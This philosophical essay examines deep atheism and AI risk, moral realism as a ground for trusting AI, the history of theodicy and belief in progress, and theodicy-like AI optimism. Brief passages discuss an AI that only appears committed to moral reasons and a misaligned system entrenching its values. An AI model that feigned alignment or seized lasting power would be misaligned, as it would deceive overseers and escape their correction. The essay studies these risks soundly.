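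A second difficulty is that evidence can quickly outweigh a very low prior. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but people need little evidence to believe there is a car in their driveway. Suppose that, in the murder example, DNA from the scene matches one of the million suspects. If the culprit was certain to match and an innocent person had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, this single test raises the odds of his guilt from about 1 in a million to about 1,000 to 1.

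Arguments of this kind can also go wrong by treating a non-random process as random. segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, discusses creationists who say that a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. Some put the probability at 1 in 10^150. These creationists overlook that only the mutations are random, while natural selection preserves those that help an organism reproduce. Shaken sand settles at random, but developers train an AI system towards behaviour they chose. They may still fail to give it the goals they intended, and estimating how likely that is requires studying the training rather than counting the possible goals.

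Yudkowsky has another reason for suspicion, which Carlsmith calls a sociological prior. He thinks people usually arrive at hopeful beliefs through wishful thinking, so when someone says that things will go well, he doubts that evidence led them to that view. This generalization about people may be fair, but it needs its own evidence.

### Beetles and hens

Because the argument depends so heavily on evidence, the accuracy of Yudkowsky's examples matters. One concerns biologists who expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so that they would not exhaust their prey. Yudkowsky ridicules this as wishful thinking and cites an experiment in which Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of flour beetles for the number of beetles in each group. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* says that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged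 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. According to Yudkowsky, adults in the small groups had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding.

Carlsmith did not find this result in the paper that Yudkowsky cites. On average, adults from the small-group lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than unselected beetles did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-group lines. He found nothing about female larvae in particular.

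However, the averages don't show that populations became small in different ways. One of Carlsmith's readers quoted a passage in which Wade explains that some populations had higher rates of cannibalism than the unselected beetles, while others developed more slowly or were less fertile. The detail about female larvae remains unsupported.

This more complicated result still supports Yudkowsky's warning that selection may not find the solution people would like, but it gives no reason to think that selection favours cruelty. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes experiments on caged hens by the animal breeder William Muir. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, he got violent birds that killed one another, and egg production fell. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, he got peaceful birds, and production rose by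 160% in six generations. He wanted more eggs both times, but only the first method let a hen succeed by harming her neighbours. The account comes from a committed advocate of group selection, but whichever side of that dispute is right, people need to know exactly what a selection process rewards to predict what it will produce.

### The cost of vigilance

Carlsmith's objection to permanent alarm draws on a post by Kaj Sotala, *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*. Sotala considers the claim that feeling safe is always irrational because something bad could happen at any moment. He points out that the same reasoning would make feeling unsafe always irrational, since things could always go well.

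He compares a person's sense of danger with the readiness levels of the US military. At the highest level, soldiers sit in their vehicles with the weapons manned and the engines running. At the lowest, one soldier in each platoon monitors the radio and mans the weapons, and the unit needs up to an hour to move. Commanders do not keep every unit at the highest level, even though an emergency is always possible, because it would waste fuel, exhaust the soldiers and stop them from doing other work. They ask whether an emergency is likely enough to justify that level of readiness.

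Someone with a 1% chance of being attacked each day would have a 97% chance of being attacked within a year, and few people face a risk that high. Sotala also argues that bodily alarm is useless against misaligned AI, even if such AI may arrive within a decade, because there is nowhere to run and the people working on the problem need to rest and think clearly.

His argument is about feelings and leaves open how seriously to take AI risk. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a driver can wear a seat belt without being frightened on every journey. But Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to checking other people's judgements, which is worth the effort only if the chance of improving on them is high enough. For example, every parent makes mistakes, but a child who checks the parent's judgements may make more.

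One of Sotala's readers defended some of the distrust. People often trust an institution only because they have never had to rely on it, and they may discover only after a disaster that their insurance company will not pay. This is a good reason to examine safeguards before they are needed, especially safeguards against a disaster that could happen only once.

### Does distrust treat nature as a person?

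A different objection, from a reader of Carlsmith's essay, is that trust and distrust are social emotions, so anyone who feels either towards nature is treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism would be closer to theism than ordinary disbelief is. A more thorough atheism would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, then to governments, corporations and AI systems, and finally to the processes that make up our own minds.

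Carlsmith's language invites the objection. He takes the phrase "overwhelming indifference of Nature" from the film-maker Werner Herzog, who used it about a man who lived among bears and was eaten by one. Carlsmith also calls nature a terrible mother who eats her babies for breakfast. But he could make most of his point without describing nature as a person. People can distrust the ice on a pond because it may not hold their weight, without supposing that it dislikes them.

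The argument has a gap. Someone betrayed by a friend has reason to expect worse of him in other matters, because a person's character tends to show in everything he does. But "nature" is a name for many processes with no shared character, and a bad experience with one is evidence about another only if the two work in similar ways. A parasitic wasp is good evidence that natural selection can produce suffering, but much weaker evidence about elections, which have different causes. Yudkowsky's test can therefore be applied to democracy or technology, but the answer has to come from studying them directly.

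AI is a special case because treating an AI system as an agent may be accurate. Whether the system has goals, and what they are, is a factual question. The reader who wanted to stop personifying nature also wanted to stop personifying AI, but that would require a separate argument.

### Intelligence as another god

Carlsmith explains that Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could remake the world but does not trust intelligence to lead it to good goals. An agent can use reasoning to learn facts, find better ways to get what it wants and discover that two of its aims conflict, but it cannot derive an entirely new basic value. If it rejects one of its aims, it does so for the sake of another it already had. This is Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions, and it leads naturally to the orthogonality thesis. For Yudkowsky, a mind is a part of nature that has become organized and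 powerful, and it has no more inherent concern for people than the rest of nature.

On Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky instead attributes human goodness to evolution, which happened to produce creatures who care about pleasure, love and friendship. These concerns suited the environment in which our ancestors lived, which helps explain why people often find what they value close at hand. An AI system with a different history might care about something else, and its intelligence would not correct this. Yudkowsky therefore trusts human values, and believes that a future that does not inherit them in detail will contain almost nothing of worth.

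This step does not follow from atheism. There could be moral truths without a God, and a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover and act on them.

### Moral realism as a ground for trusting AI

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Carlsmith concentrates on non-naturalists, who say moral facts are as real as the facts of science but lie outside the natural world. He distinguishes two forms of their view.

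In the first form of realism, moral facts have no influence on nature, so they played no part in how evolution and upbringing shaped our moral intuitions. Carlsmith thinks this view makes moral knowledge hopeless, since our intuitions would match the facts only by great luck. The view also gives no reason to expect humans and AI to agree. The standard example of an AI with alien goals is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. On this view, we have no more reason to think our values are the true ones than the machine has to think its own are.

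In the second form, moral facts do influence us, because careful thought about ethics brings people into some kind of contact with the truth. Carlsmith thinks this fits better with the way even defenders of the first form talk, since they treat moral intuitions as evidence. It also implies that intelligent aliens and AI systems should agree with us about morality once we are all clever enough, just as they should about mathematics. The paperclip machine would reason about what it ought to do, discover the value of friendship and beauty, and change its behavior without developers needing to train it to behave well.

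Carlsmith thinks this can look like leftover theism. Theists expect a good power to guide the world, and this kind of realist expects one to guide every sufficiently intelligent mind. He also notes that both sometimes defend their views by warning that life would be meaningless if they were wrong. That would be a reason to wish they were right, but not evidence that they are.

The resemblance to theism does not refute the expectation that minds will converge on moral principles, because expecting aliens to discover arithmetic has the same structure and is not theism. One of Carlsmith's readers thought he had overlooked the best version of moral realism, in which moral claims have much the same status as mathematical ones. Aliens would probably develop something equivalent to the natural numbers because any advanced reasoner would find them useful, and different minds might converge on some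 moral principles for similar reasons. The reader did not think this would solve the problem of AI risk.

Moral realism gives a reason to trust advanced AI only if reasoning can reveal moral truth and knowing that truth reliably changes what a mind wants. Carlsmith says that few realists expect reason alone to make AI safe. Many would say that an AI system could understand morality perfectly and remain unmoved, as people sometimes accept that they should give money to charity and then keep it. In that case, developers would still have to instil good motives, much as parents do with children. This is nearly the same practical problem as it was for Yudkowsky, who also expects a superintelligence to know exactly what humans mean by "good".

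### A reply without a supernatural channel

In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), Łukasz Stafiniak and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, deny that reason needs a link to anything outside nature. They call deep atheism "a theology masquerading as the absence of theology" because it assumes that reality is indifferent to value. They think this assumption needs as much argument as the claim that reality has a moral structure.

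Stafiniak and Claude's own account has four layers. Causation gives rise to the regularities of physics, and some physical systems acquire functions, such as the immune system's function of defending the body. A few of these systems also represent the world and themselves, and so have a point of view. The two hold that moral facts are facts about what it is to be one such point of view among others. A mind can discover them by reflecting on its own situation, much as it discovers truths of logic.

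They accept that the orthogonality thesis may be true of raw intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. But they distinguish intelligence from rationality, which includes the ability to examine one's goals and revise them for good reasons. They think a rational being has a way to discover moral truth, because it can recognize that others also have points of view.

This removes the need for a supernatural channel, but a mind can recognize other minds without caring about them. A skilled con artist understands his victim's point of view and uses it to rob her. To connect recognition with caring, Stafiniak and Claude would have to show that a mind which fully understood its situation would also be moved by it. They do not claim to have shown this for every intelligent system, and they allow that a powerful optimizer could treat moral reasons as just another feature of the world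 to work around.

Their second argument poses a dilemma for the idea that human values are a tiny target which a slightly misdirected AI would miss. If people with very different values would come to agree after enough reflection, then Aztec priests who sacrificed children and modern supporters of human rights would end up with the same values, so those values must be reachable from a huge range of starting points. If people would never agree, there is no single target for an AI to miss.

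Neither half of the dilemma is decisive. Aztec priests and human-rights campaigners share human brains and childhoods, so even if they would converge, a mind with a very different origin might not. Language models get some of this shared background from human writing, but how much is uncertain. As for the other half, people who disagree about the best future can still all reject some possibilities. Nearly every human culture might consider a future without any conscious beings a failure, even though those cultures have no common ideal.

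Stafiniak and Claude do not conclude that AI is safe. They worry less about small errors in an AI system's values than about a system that is stably and confidently wrong and has the power to make its values permanent. They argue that people eventually gave up child sacrifice because humans can be moved by reasons. An AI system might respond to moral reasons only when doing so served some other goal, and it could look the same from the outside as one that was sincerely committed to them. Stafiniak and Claude say that we do not yet have the tools to tell which kind we are building.

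## How belief in providence became belief in progress

When Yudkowsky stopped believing in God, he kept the feeling that everything would be all right in the end. Similarly, in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, European philosophers who had relied on God's choice of this world came to rely on nature, and then on history, to turn suffering into something good.

The American philosopher Susan Neiman argues in *Evil in Modern Thought* (2002) that the problem of evil outlasted belief in providence because it was never only about God. In her view, people can state the problem in theological or secular terms, but either way they are asking whether the world as a whole makes sense. When we call something evil, we are saying that it "shatters our trust in the world", and atheists can lose that trust too. Her two main cases are the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 and Auschwitz. Understanding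 Society's *Evil and the history of philosophy (Neiman)* (2021) rejects her larger thesis, that this problem is the root of modern philosophy, because European philosophers had too many other questions for any one to be the root. That criticism seems right, but it doesn't refute her narrower claim that people can give up God and still want an account in which the horrors serve some purpose.

### Leibniz's guarantee

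In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a selection from his *Theodicy* of 1710, Leibniz argues that this world must be the best possible because God knows every possible world, has the power to create any of them and is too good to choose less than the best. Leibniz admits that he cannot show in detail why a world without sin and misery would be worse, since he would have to compare infinities. Instead, he tells readers to infer this from the fact that God chose this world. Strickland (2019), in *Staying Optimistic*, points out that on this view experience can neither prove nor disprove the doctrine, because nobody has experienced the whole of this world, let alone the others.

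Leibniz uses "world" to mean everything that will ever exist. He holds that its perfection lies partly in the variety of its creatures and the simplicity of its laws, that much of its happiness comes after death, and that the best whole need not have the best parts. The happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims, but not the only one or even the final one. Leibniz even says God might have been right to give human beings reason if it did them more harm than good, though he denies that it did.

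God's character therefore guarantees the outcome, but that outcome is compatible with almost anything that could happen on earth, including humanity being ruined by its own inventions. Leibniz assures individuals that God will see to the welfare of the virtuous, in the next life if necessary. Strickland thinks readers often overlook this practical side of the doctrine, which was meant to make people content.

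Christian August Crusius, a German philosopher and Lutheran pastor, objected in 1745 that there is no best world, because every world is finite and God could always add more perfection to it. Leibniz had already answered that this is true of a single creature but not of a universe that lasts forever. He also argued that if there were no best world, God would have had no reason to create any. But an infinite universe might still contain pain that it would be better without, so being infinite doesn't prove that it couldn't be improved.

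### Lisbon

On 1 November 1755, All Saints' Day, an earthquake struck Lisbon while the churches were full, and a tsunami and fires followed. *Paths of Providence* puts the deaths at 10,000 to 15,000. In *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, Voltaire wrote of a hundred thousand and asked the philosophers who say "All's well" to come and look at the ruins.

Voltaire questions the explanations offered for the disaster. If God was punishing vice, why did he strike Lisbon and spare London and Paris, and what had the infants done? If the explosion was necessary, why could an unlimited power not have set it off in a desert? Voltaire also objects to consoling people with the good that will come of their suffering. Even if others will rebuild the palaces and the north will grow rich on Lisbon's loss, he thinks it would be an outrage to tell the dying so. He compares it to comforting a man with the thought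 that his corpse will feed a thousand worms. This objection is close to antitheodicy, since it does not depend on whether the promised good is real.

The poem still ends with hope. Voltaire calls the belief that all is well now an idle dream, and keeps only the hope, without any guarantee, that all will be well one day. He seems to be thinking of a life after death, so this is not yet a belief in progress.

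Rousseau replied in August 1756, in *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, that optimism consoled him and the poem drove him to despair. He also argued that nature had not put twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in one place, and that many people died because they stayed for their clothes, papers or money. Some of what looked like natural evil therefore resulted from human choices, and people could choose differently. Neiman gives this line of thought great importance. If evils entered the world through history, people may be able to remove them through history, without waiting for a miracle, though Rousseau's argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

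Strickland shows that support for Leibniz's optimism had largely dried up by the mid-1740s, before the earthquake that is often said to have destroyed it. The word "optimism" itself came from a hostile review that Louis Castel published in 1737. Critics usually complained that the doctrine left God no free choice and ignored the Fall. In 1753 the Berlin Academy chose optimism as the subject of its 1755 essay prize, and Strickland knows of only one entry, out of at least eighteen, that defended it. Among the later critics he surveys, only Voltaire brought up the earthquake. Many critics also misunderstood the doctrine. *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism* notes that both men took Leibniz to mean that everything is good, when his claim was about the whole.

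### Kant's plan of nature

By 1784 the basis for expecting a good outcome had shifted from God toward human history. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, Kant looks for a purpose in history that its participants never intended, and he argues that their quarrels advance it.

Kant calls the mechanism "unsocial sociability". People need company, but each also wants everything his own way. The resulting rivalry overcomes their laziness and brings out talents that would have stayed hidden if they had lived like contented shepherds. Similarly, trees in a forest grow tall and straight because they compete for light. States go through the same process. War, armaments and debt exhaust them until they accept a league of nations, which they could have arrived at by reason from the start. Rulers who restrict their subjects' freedom damage commerce, and so weaken themselves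 against their rivals.

This has the structure of a theodicy, since the evils are the means to the good. Kant himself calls his project a justification of nature, "or, better, of Providence".

Rivalry alone would not guarantee progress, because it can also end in ruin. Kant's guarantee comes from the premise that all of a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop fully. He argues that human reason can develop fully only over many generations, so the species must eventually reach conditions that allow it. He supports the premise by observing that a useless organ would contradict the idea of a purposeful nature. Darwin's theory later removed that support, because natural selection leaves some creatures with useless organs, and most species have died out regardless of their capacities.

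Kant presents the idea of a natural plan cautiously. He says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of nature's path, and he offers the plan as a guiding thread for historians. He also considers the possibility that human discord will prepare "a hell of evils" and destroy civilization. He answers by asking whether it is reasonable to assume purpose in the parts of nature and deny it to the whole. But anyone who sees no purpose in the parts can consistently deny it to the whole. Kant concedes that without a natural plan nobody could reasonably hope for the consoling future he describes. Seven years later, he published an essay on the failure of theodicies.

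Belief in progress, unlike belief in providence, offers nothing to people who suffer and die before conditions improve. Kant finds it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will live in. On Leibniz's view, a virtuous victim of the Lisbon earthquake could still be happy after death, but the league of nations Kant hoped for would do nothing for people who died before it existed.

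### Hegel's theodicy and Teilhard's ascent

G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on the philosophy of history in Berlin in the 1820s, openly accepted the word theodicy. He says in his *Philosophy of History* that Leibniz tried to justify God in vague, abstract terms, and that he himself will do it through what actually happened. He is impatient with believers who see the hand of God when someone in trouble gets unexpected help but think it presumptuous to look for God's plan in the history of nations.

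Hegel believed that Reason governs the world and that history is the growth of people's awareness that they are free. In his scheme, which is crude about most of the world, the ancient East knew that one person is free, Greece and Rome knew that some are, and the Germanic peoples learned from Christianity that all are. He acknowledges the suffering in this history, calling it a "slaughter-bench" and its periods of happiness blank pages. People follow their own passions and serve the larger aim without knowing it. He compares this to building a house. The builders use wind, water and fire, and the finished house keeps out the wind and rain and resists fire.

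For Hegel, Reason secures the outcome because it has unlimited power and nothing outside it can defeat it. He says that philosophy has already proved this and that the study of history will confirm it. The confirmation is weak, however, because a historian who is already certain that Reason rules can count every ruined kingdom as one of its means. Hegel nearly admits this when he remarks that the world looks rational to anyone who looks at it rationally.

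A century later Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, extended the story from human history to the cosmos. Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, describes him as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, watching the moon rise over the trenches and thinking that the earth would one day be as dead. Teilhard concluded that intelligence would survive the death of the planets, but only by leaving the human body behind. He saw cosmic history as an unstoppable ascent towards more complex minds, with technology building a kind of planetary brain, and he counted the war as a growing pain. He wrote of the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and compared our successors to a tumour that pushes its host aside.

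Teilhard is extreme, but none of these writers promised that living people would be safe or happy. Leibniz guaranteed the perfection of the universe, Kant the development of the human species' capacities, Hegel freedom and Teilhard intelligence. Some present-day AI manifestos also offer guarantees of this kind, and whether they should comfort anyone depends on what they cover.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on the ancestry of progress

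The German philosopher Karl Löwith thought this history discredited the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he argues that modern philosophies of history are secularized eschatology, the doctrine of last things such as the coming of the Messiah and the Last Judgment. The Greeks and Romans mostly thought of time as a cycle in which cities grow and decay. Jews and Christians introduced a single history, running from a creation to a final fulfilment. Löwith held that the modern idea of progress could only have come from this view of history, and that it kept the Christian hope but dropped the God who had justified it. In his phrase, modern people see with one eye of faith and one of reason, and he thought they saw badly as a result.

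In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Blumenberg (1983) denies that believers in progress took over a Christian idea. He argues that they expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing, whereas Christians expected God to break into history from outside. For most of the Christian era, he adds, people feared the end of the world more than they hoped for it, which gave them little reason to build for the future.

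He traces the idea of progress to two experiences in the seventeenth century. Scientists stopped treating Aristotle as a fixed authority and began to see knowledge as something many people could add to over generations. Writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as permanent models of perfection. Later thinkers extended the idea to technology and then to society. At this stage, the idea was only that things can get better, because they already had in some fields.

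Blumenberg argues that so many philosophers went on to call progress inevitable because Christianity had claimed to explain the whole course of history, which led people to expect such an explanation. When modern thinkers gave up the Christian explanation, they still felt obliged to have one, so they stretched the modest idea of progress to cover the whole of history. Blumenberg calls this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes over the position of an old one without having the same content.

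Löwith could reply that the Greeks' lack of a philosophy of history cannot be an accident. Blumenberg accepts that Christianity was necessary, but thinks it supplied the problem. In his account, late medieval theologians put such weight on God's unlimited will that people could no longer rely on the order of the world and turned to what they could build for themselves. Detlaf's *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique* defends Löwith against the charge that he treats an idea as a fixed substance passed from one age to the next.

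Both accounts fit some of the evidence. Kant's use of "Providence" and Hegel's use of "theodicy" fit Löwith's. But Kant's essay also contains claims about debt, trade and war that do not come from eschatology, and Blumenberg explains how these became part of a plan for the whole of history. His account is also more useful, because it separates a testable belief from a guarantee that people cannot test.

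According to his translator, Robert Wallace, Blumenberg also thinks that some modern thinkers replaced providence with the general assumption that the world is essentially dangerous to human beings, who must therefore aim above all at self-preservation. This example bears on deep atheism, because Yudkowsky's warning that we are never safe could be a reoccupation of the same kind.

### Apocalypse, extinction and AI

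Moynihan finds ideas inherited from religion on both sides of the argument over AI. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and safety advocates, who want to slow or control its development, both expect a threshold beyond which everything recognizably human might disappear.

Some accelerationists say that technology and capital are assembling superintelligence by themselves, and treat regulation as an obstacle to destiny. Moynihan suspects a few of them welcome the end of humanity mainly to get attention. He compares them to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become godlike by throwing off moral restraint.

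Moynihan compares the feared superintelligence to the God of some late medieval theologians, a being of pure power not bound by human ideas of virtue. These theologians distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do, and Moynihan likens this to the distinction between unaligned and aligned AI. The parallel is loose, because the theologians were describing one God who had in fact kept to a moral order, while engineers have to produce a system that will keep to one. He is more persuasive about people's hopes for AI. Some expect an aligned superintelligence to answer every question and end disagreement, which is much like the thousand years of happiness that Christians expected on earth. Others want to fill the universe with conscious life, as earlier theists believed God had already done.

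The fear of extinction differs from the fear of an apocalypse, in which God completes the moral order of the universe by punishing the wicked and showing that suffering had a purpose. Extinction would remove the only creatures known to care about right and wrong, and the universe would continue without them. Moynihan has argued since a 2020 book that the idea of human extinction is distinctly modern. It was hard to take seriously while people believed that God, or nature's plan, would not let history end early. So although predictions of AI doom can sound like the Book of Revelation, their central fear assumes that there is no providence to prevent extinction.

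Moynihan concedes that religious expectations can still distort how people think about extinction, and believes he overstretched the idea himself in that book's conclusion. His clearest example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with great sorrow about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan explains this sorrow by arguing that people feel cheated of an inheritance only if part of them still thinks they were owed it. He insists that none of this shows that AI systems cannot pose extreme or existential risks.

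### The charge of "secular religion"

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, Yudkowsky's rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls this group a new secular religion, which atheists invented to replace the meaning and hope they had lost, and in which people are to build heaven themselves.

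In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. If working together for a better world counts as religion, Brennan is in favour of religion. Brennan also points out that the real disagreement is factual. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years. Calling the worry religious doesn't settle who is right. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths, so it is little help in deciding which of them to believe.

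AI enthusiasts face a more literal charge of religious belief. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered to worship a godhead based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks technologists repeat religious patterns because they fear death and want to control what nobody can. Evans and Meza (2022), in *The Techno-Theodicy*, similarly argue that people now see technology as the only thing that can save humanity from itself.

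Few enthusiasts belong to Levandowski's church, and those who don't can point to results. Brennan notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of fifteen, and that 96% now do. That is a reason to expect good things from some new technologies, whatever the religious beliefs of the engineers who build them. But it supports a belief in Blumenberg's modest kind of progress, not in salvation.

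### When a belief's origin is evidence against it

Kant hoped that nature would produce a Kepler of history. Johannes Kepler's search for divine harmony in the heavens led him to believe, wrongly, that God had spaced the planets' orbits by fitting the five regular solids inside one another. The same search led him to the correct law relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun. Astronomers found out which idea was right by measuring.

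A belief's origin does matter when the belief itself is offered as evidence. Suppose that people who grew up with stories of a final salvation have a 60% chance of expecting AI to bring one, whether or not it will. Their expectation is then no evidence either way. Learning that a belief came from an unreliable source removes the support the source seemed to give it, but adds no evidence that the belief is false. Any independent argument for the belief is unaffected.

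The religious origins of the belief in progress therefore do the most damage to the claim that progress is inevitable, since Kant himself based that hope on a natural plan. They do less damage to his prediction that the burdens of war would drive states into a union, which can be judged against events whatever he believed about providence. The two world wars count against any optimistic version of that prediction, and the founding of the United Nations counts somewhat in its favour.

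The same test distinguishes between beliefs about AI. Whether a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone depends on its goals and abilities, and researchers can investigate both. The belief that an aligned one would bring history to a perfect end has less support. Moynihan cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some great goods cannot exist together, so choosing between them may always involve a loss. If Berlin was right, more intelligence would not remove the conflict, and anyone who expects otherwise needs a reason that doesn't come from the old promise of a last day.

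## AI optimism that reasons like a theodicy

Hegel called his own account of history a theodicy. Some AI optimists argue in a similar way, though few would use the word for their own work. They assure readers that the future will be good overall and treat the harms on the way there as part of the process. Other optimists sound similar but are only weighing harms against benefits. Unlike a theodicy, which always concludes in God's favor, this weighing can lead to a conclusion against AI.

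### A four-part test

An optimistic argument has the form of a theodicy to the extent that it does four things:

1. It assures the outcome of the whole, such as human history or the world economy, instead of estimating how likely a good outcome is.
2. It presents harms as necessary for that outcome.
3. It puts off the proof to a future that nobody can yet check.
4. It names no observation that would count against it.

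This test is the author's own, and none of the writers discussed below proposed it. Each part has a precedent in an older theodicy. Leibniz assured his readers of the perfection of the universe, and Kant treated rivalry and war as the means to a league of nations. In Adams's theodicy, a murdered child receives her compensation after death, where no living person can check. And people can appeal to God's hidden reasons no matter how much suffering there is.

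An argument can meet all four conditions and still have a true conclusion. Arguing this way can also be rational. Leibniz could rely on God to secure the outcome. An argument without God needs something else that can and certainly will secure it, and that standard is hard for a market or a research programme to meet.

### Andreessen's upward spiral

The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest to meeting the whole test. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the assurance comes from what he calls the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land for the combination of technology and markets. Entrepreneurs look for high prices and bring them down by producing more. Customers spend the money they save on other things, which creates new work. Andreessen thinks human wants have no limit, so the process "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". He also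 believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those caused by technology.

Some of Andreessen's evidence is good. He points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the economic value of their inventions and the rest goes to society. But Nordhaus's figure describes how people divide the benefits of an invention, and doesn't measure the harms. Three centuries of growth are a reason to expect more growth, but not to expect it forever. Andreessen treats modest progress as a guarantee, in the way Blumenberg described.

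He is less clear about whether harms are necessary. Like Kant, he thinks selfish people can serve a good they do not intend, and he quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker who feed us out of self-interest. He also accepts that machines take some choices away from people, but argues that the freedom people gain from abundance more than offsets the loss. Saying that a benefit outweighs the harm is a weaker claim than Kant's.

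Andreessen's predictions can't be checked any time soon. He looks forward to 50 billion people or more, settlements on other planets and goods as cheap as pencils, but he gives no dates. He also leaves little room for contrary evidence. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", and he thinks the people it has captured are suffering from resentment. Readers who accept this can dismiss a warning without asking whether it is correct. Human extinction would prove him wrong, but no one would survive to learn that. An unsolved problem short of extinction can't count against him, because he can always say that it needs more technology.

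Andreessen denies that he is a utopian. He says he believes in "testing ideas empirically", and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The text supports both readings because Andreessen contradicts himself. He defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology to make sure that Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns comes true. According to this law, technological advances speed up further advances. A real law of history would hold without anyone's help, whereas in an open future this spiral can stop.

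His list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two leading voices of effective accelerationism.

### Altman's two essays

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify. The best-known prediction in his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, is that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, though he added that "it may take longer" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). The technology writer M.G. Siegler calculated that "a few thousand days" could mean anything from 3,000 days to just under 10,000, which would put the latest date in February 2052. He thought Altman's qualification removed even that limit.

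AI has advanced so quickly since then that the vague date now matters less. Altman has also made more exact forecasts. In June 2025, he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. That was a good prediction. By January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, was reporting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might make the same ones, so their success does not show that the outcome will be good.

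Altman mostly offers reassurance on that question. He writes that people can adapt to "almost anything" and that most of the path ahead "is now lit". He compares technological progress to a curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If he is right, people at every point on the curve, including just before a catastrophe, would find the future alarming and the past unremarkable, so neither reaction is evidence of whether they are in danger.

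Altman does state conditions, though. He says that developers must first solve the alignment problem, and that society should then make superintelligence cheap and keep any person, company or country from holding too much of it. He cites social media feeds as AI that is already misaligned, because they exploit people's short-term preferences against their long-term ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still reads the essay as an attempt to persuade people that everything will be fine. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he objects that things will very clearly not be fine by default.

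They disagree about how likely Altman's conditions are to be met. A promise that things will go well if developers solve alignment is compatible with a 90% or a 10% chance that they will, and Altman gives no figure. In September 2026, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

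*The Gentle Singularity* ends by asking for a smooth and uneventful passage through superintelligence, in a line that begins "May we." The line sounds like a prayer, and since people do not usually pray for what they believe is guaranteed, it suggests some doubt about the outcome.

### Four replies to evil, applied to AI

Both men use arguments that resemble the standard replies to the problem of evil. Andreessen gives a version of the greater-good reply when he argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Unlike an omnipotent God, AI developers have the excuse that they may be unable to save those lives without taking some risk. But they still have to show that a slower and safer route to the same benefits would be worse.

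Hick's idea that hardship forms character resembles the hope that early accidents will teach people to handle AI. Altman expects that "some things will go really wrong" and that people will "learn and adapt quickly". In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne explore a stranger argument for early accidents, which they offer as a philosophical puzzle and not as a policy. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and a more powerful AI fails more destructively, then safety measures that only postpone the first failure make it worse by giving AI time to become more powerful.

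A little algebra shows how well safety measures would have to work to escape this argument. Suppose that without them a failure with harm h is certain. With them, there is a probability q that no failure ever happens, but any failure that does happen causes a larger harm H. The measures reduce the expected harm only if

(1 − q) × H < h, which means that q > 1 − h/H.

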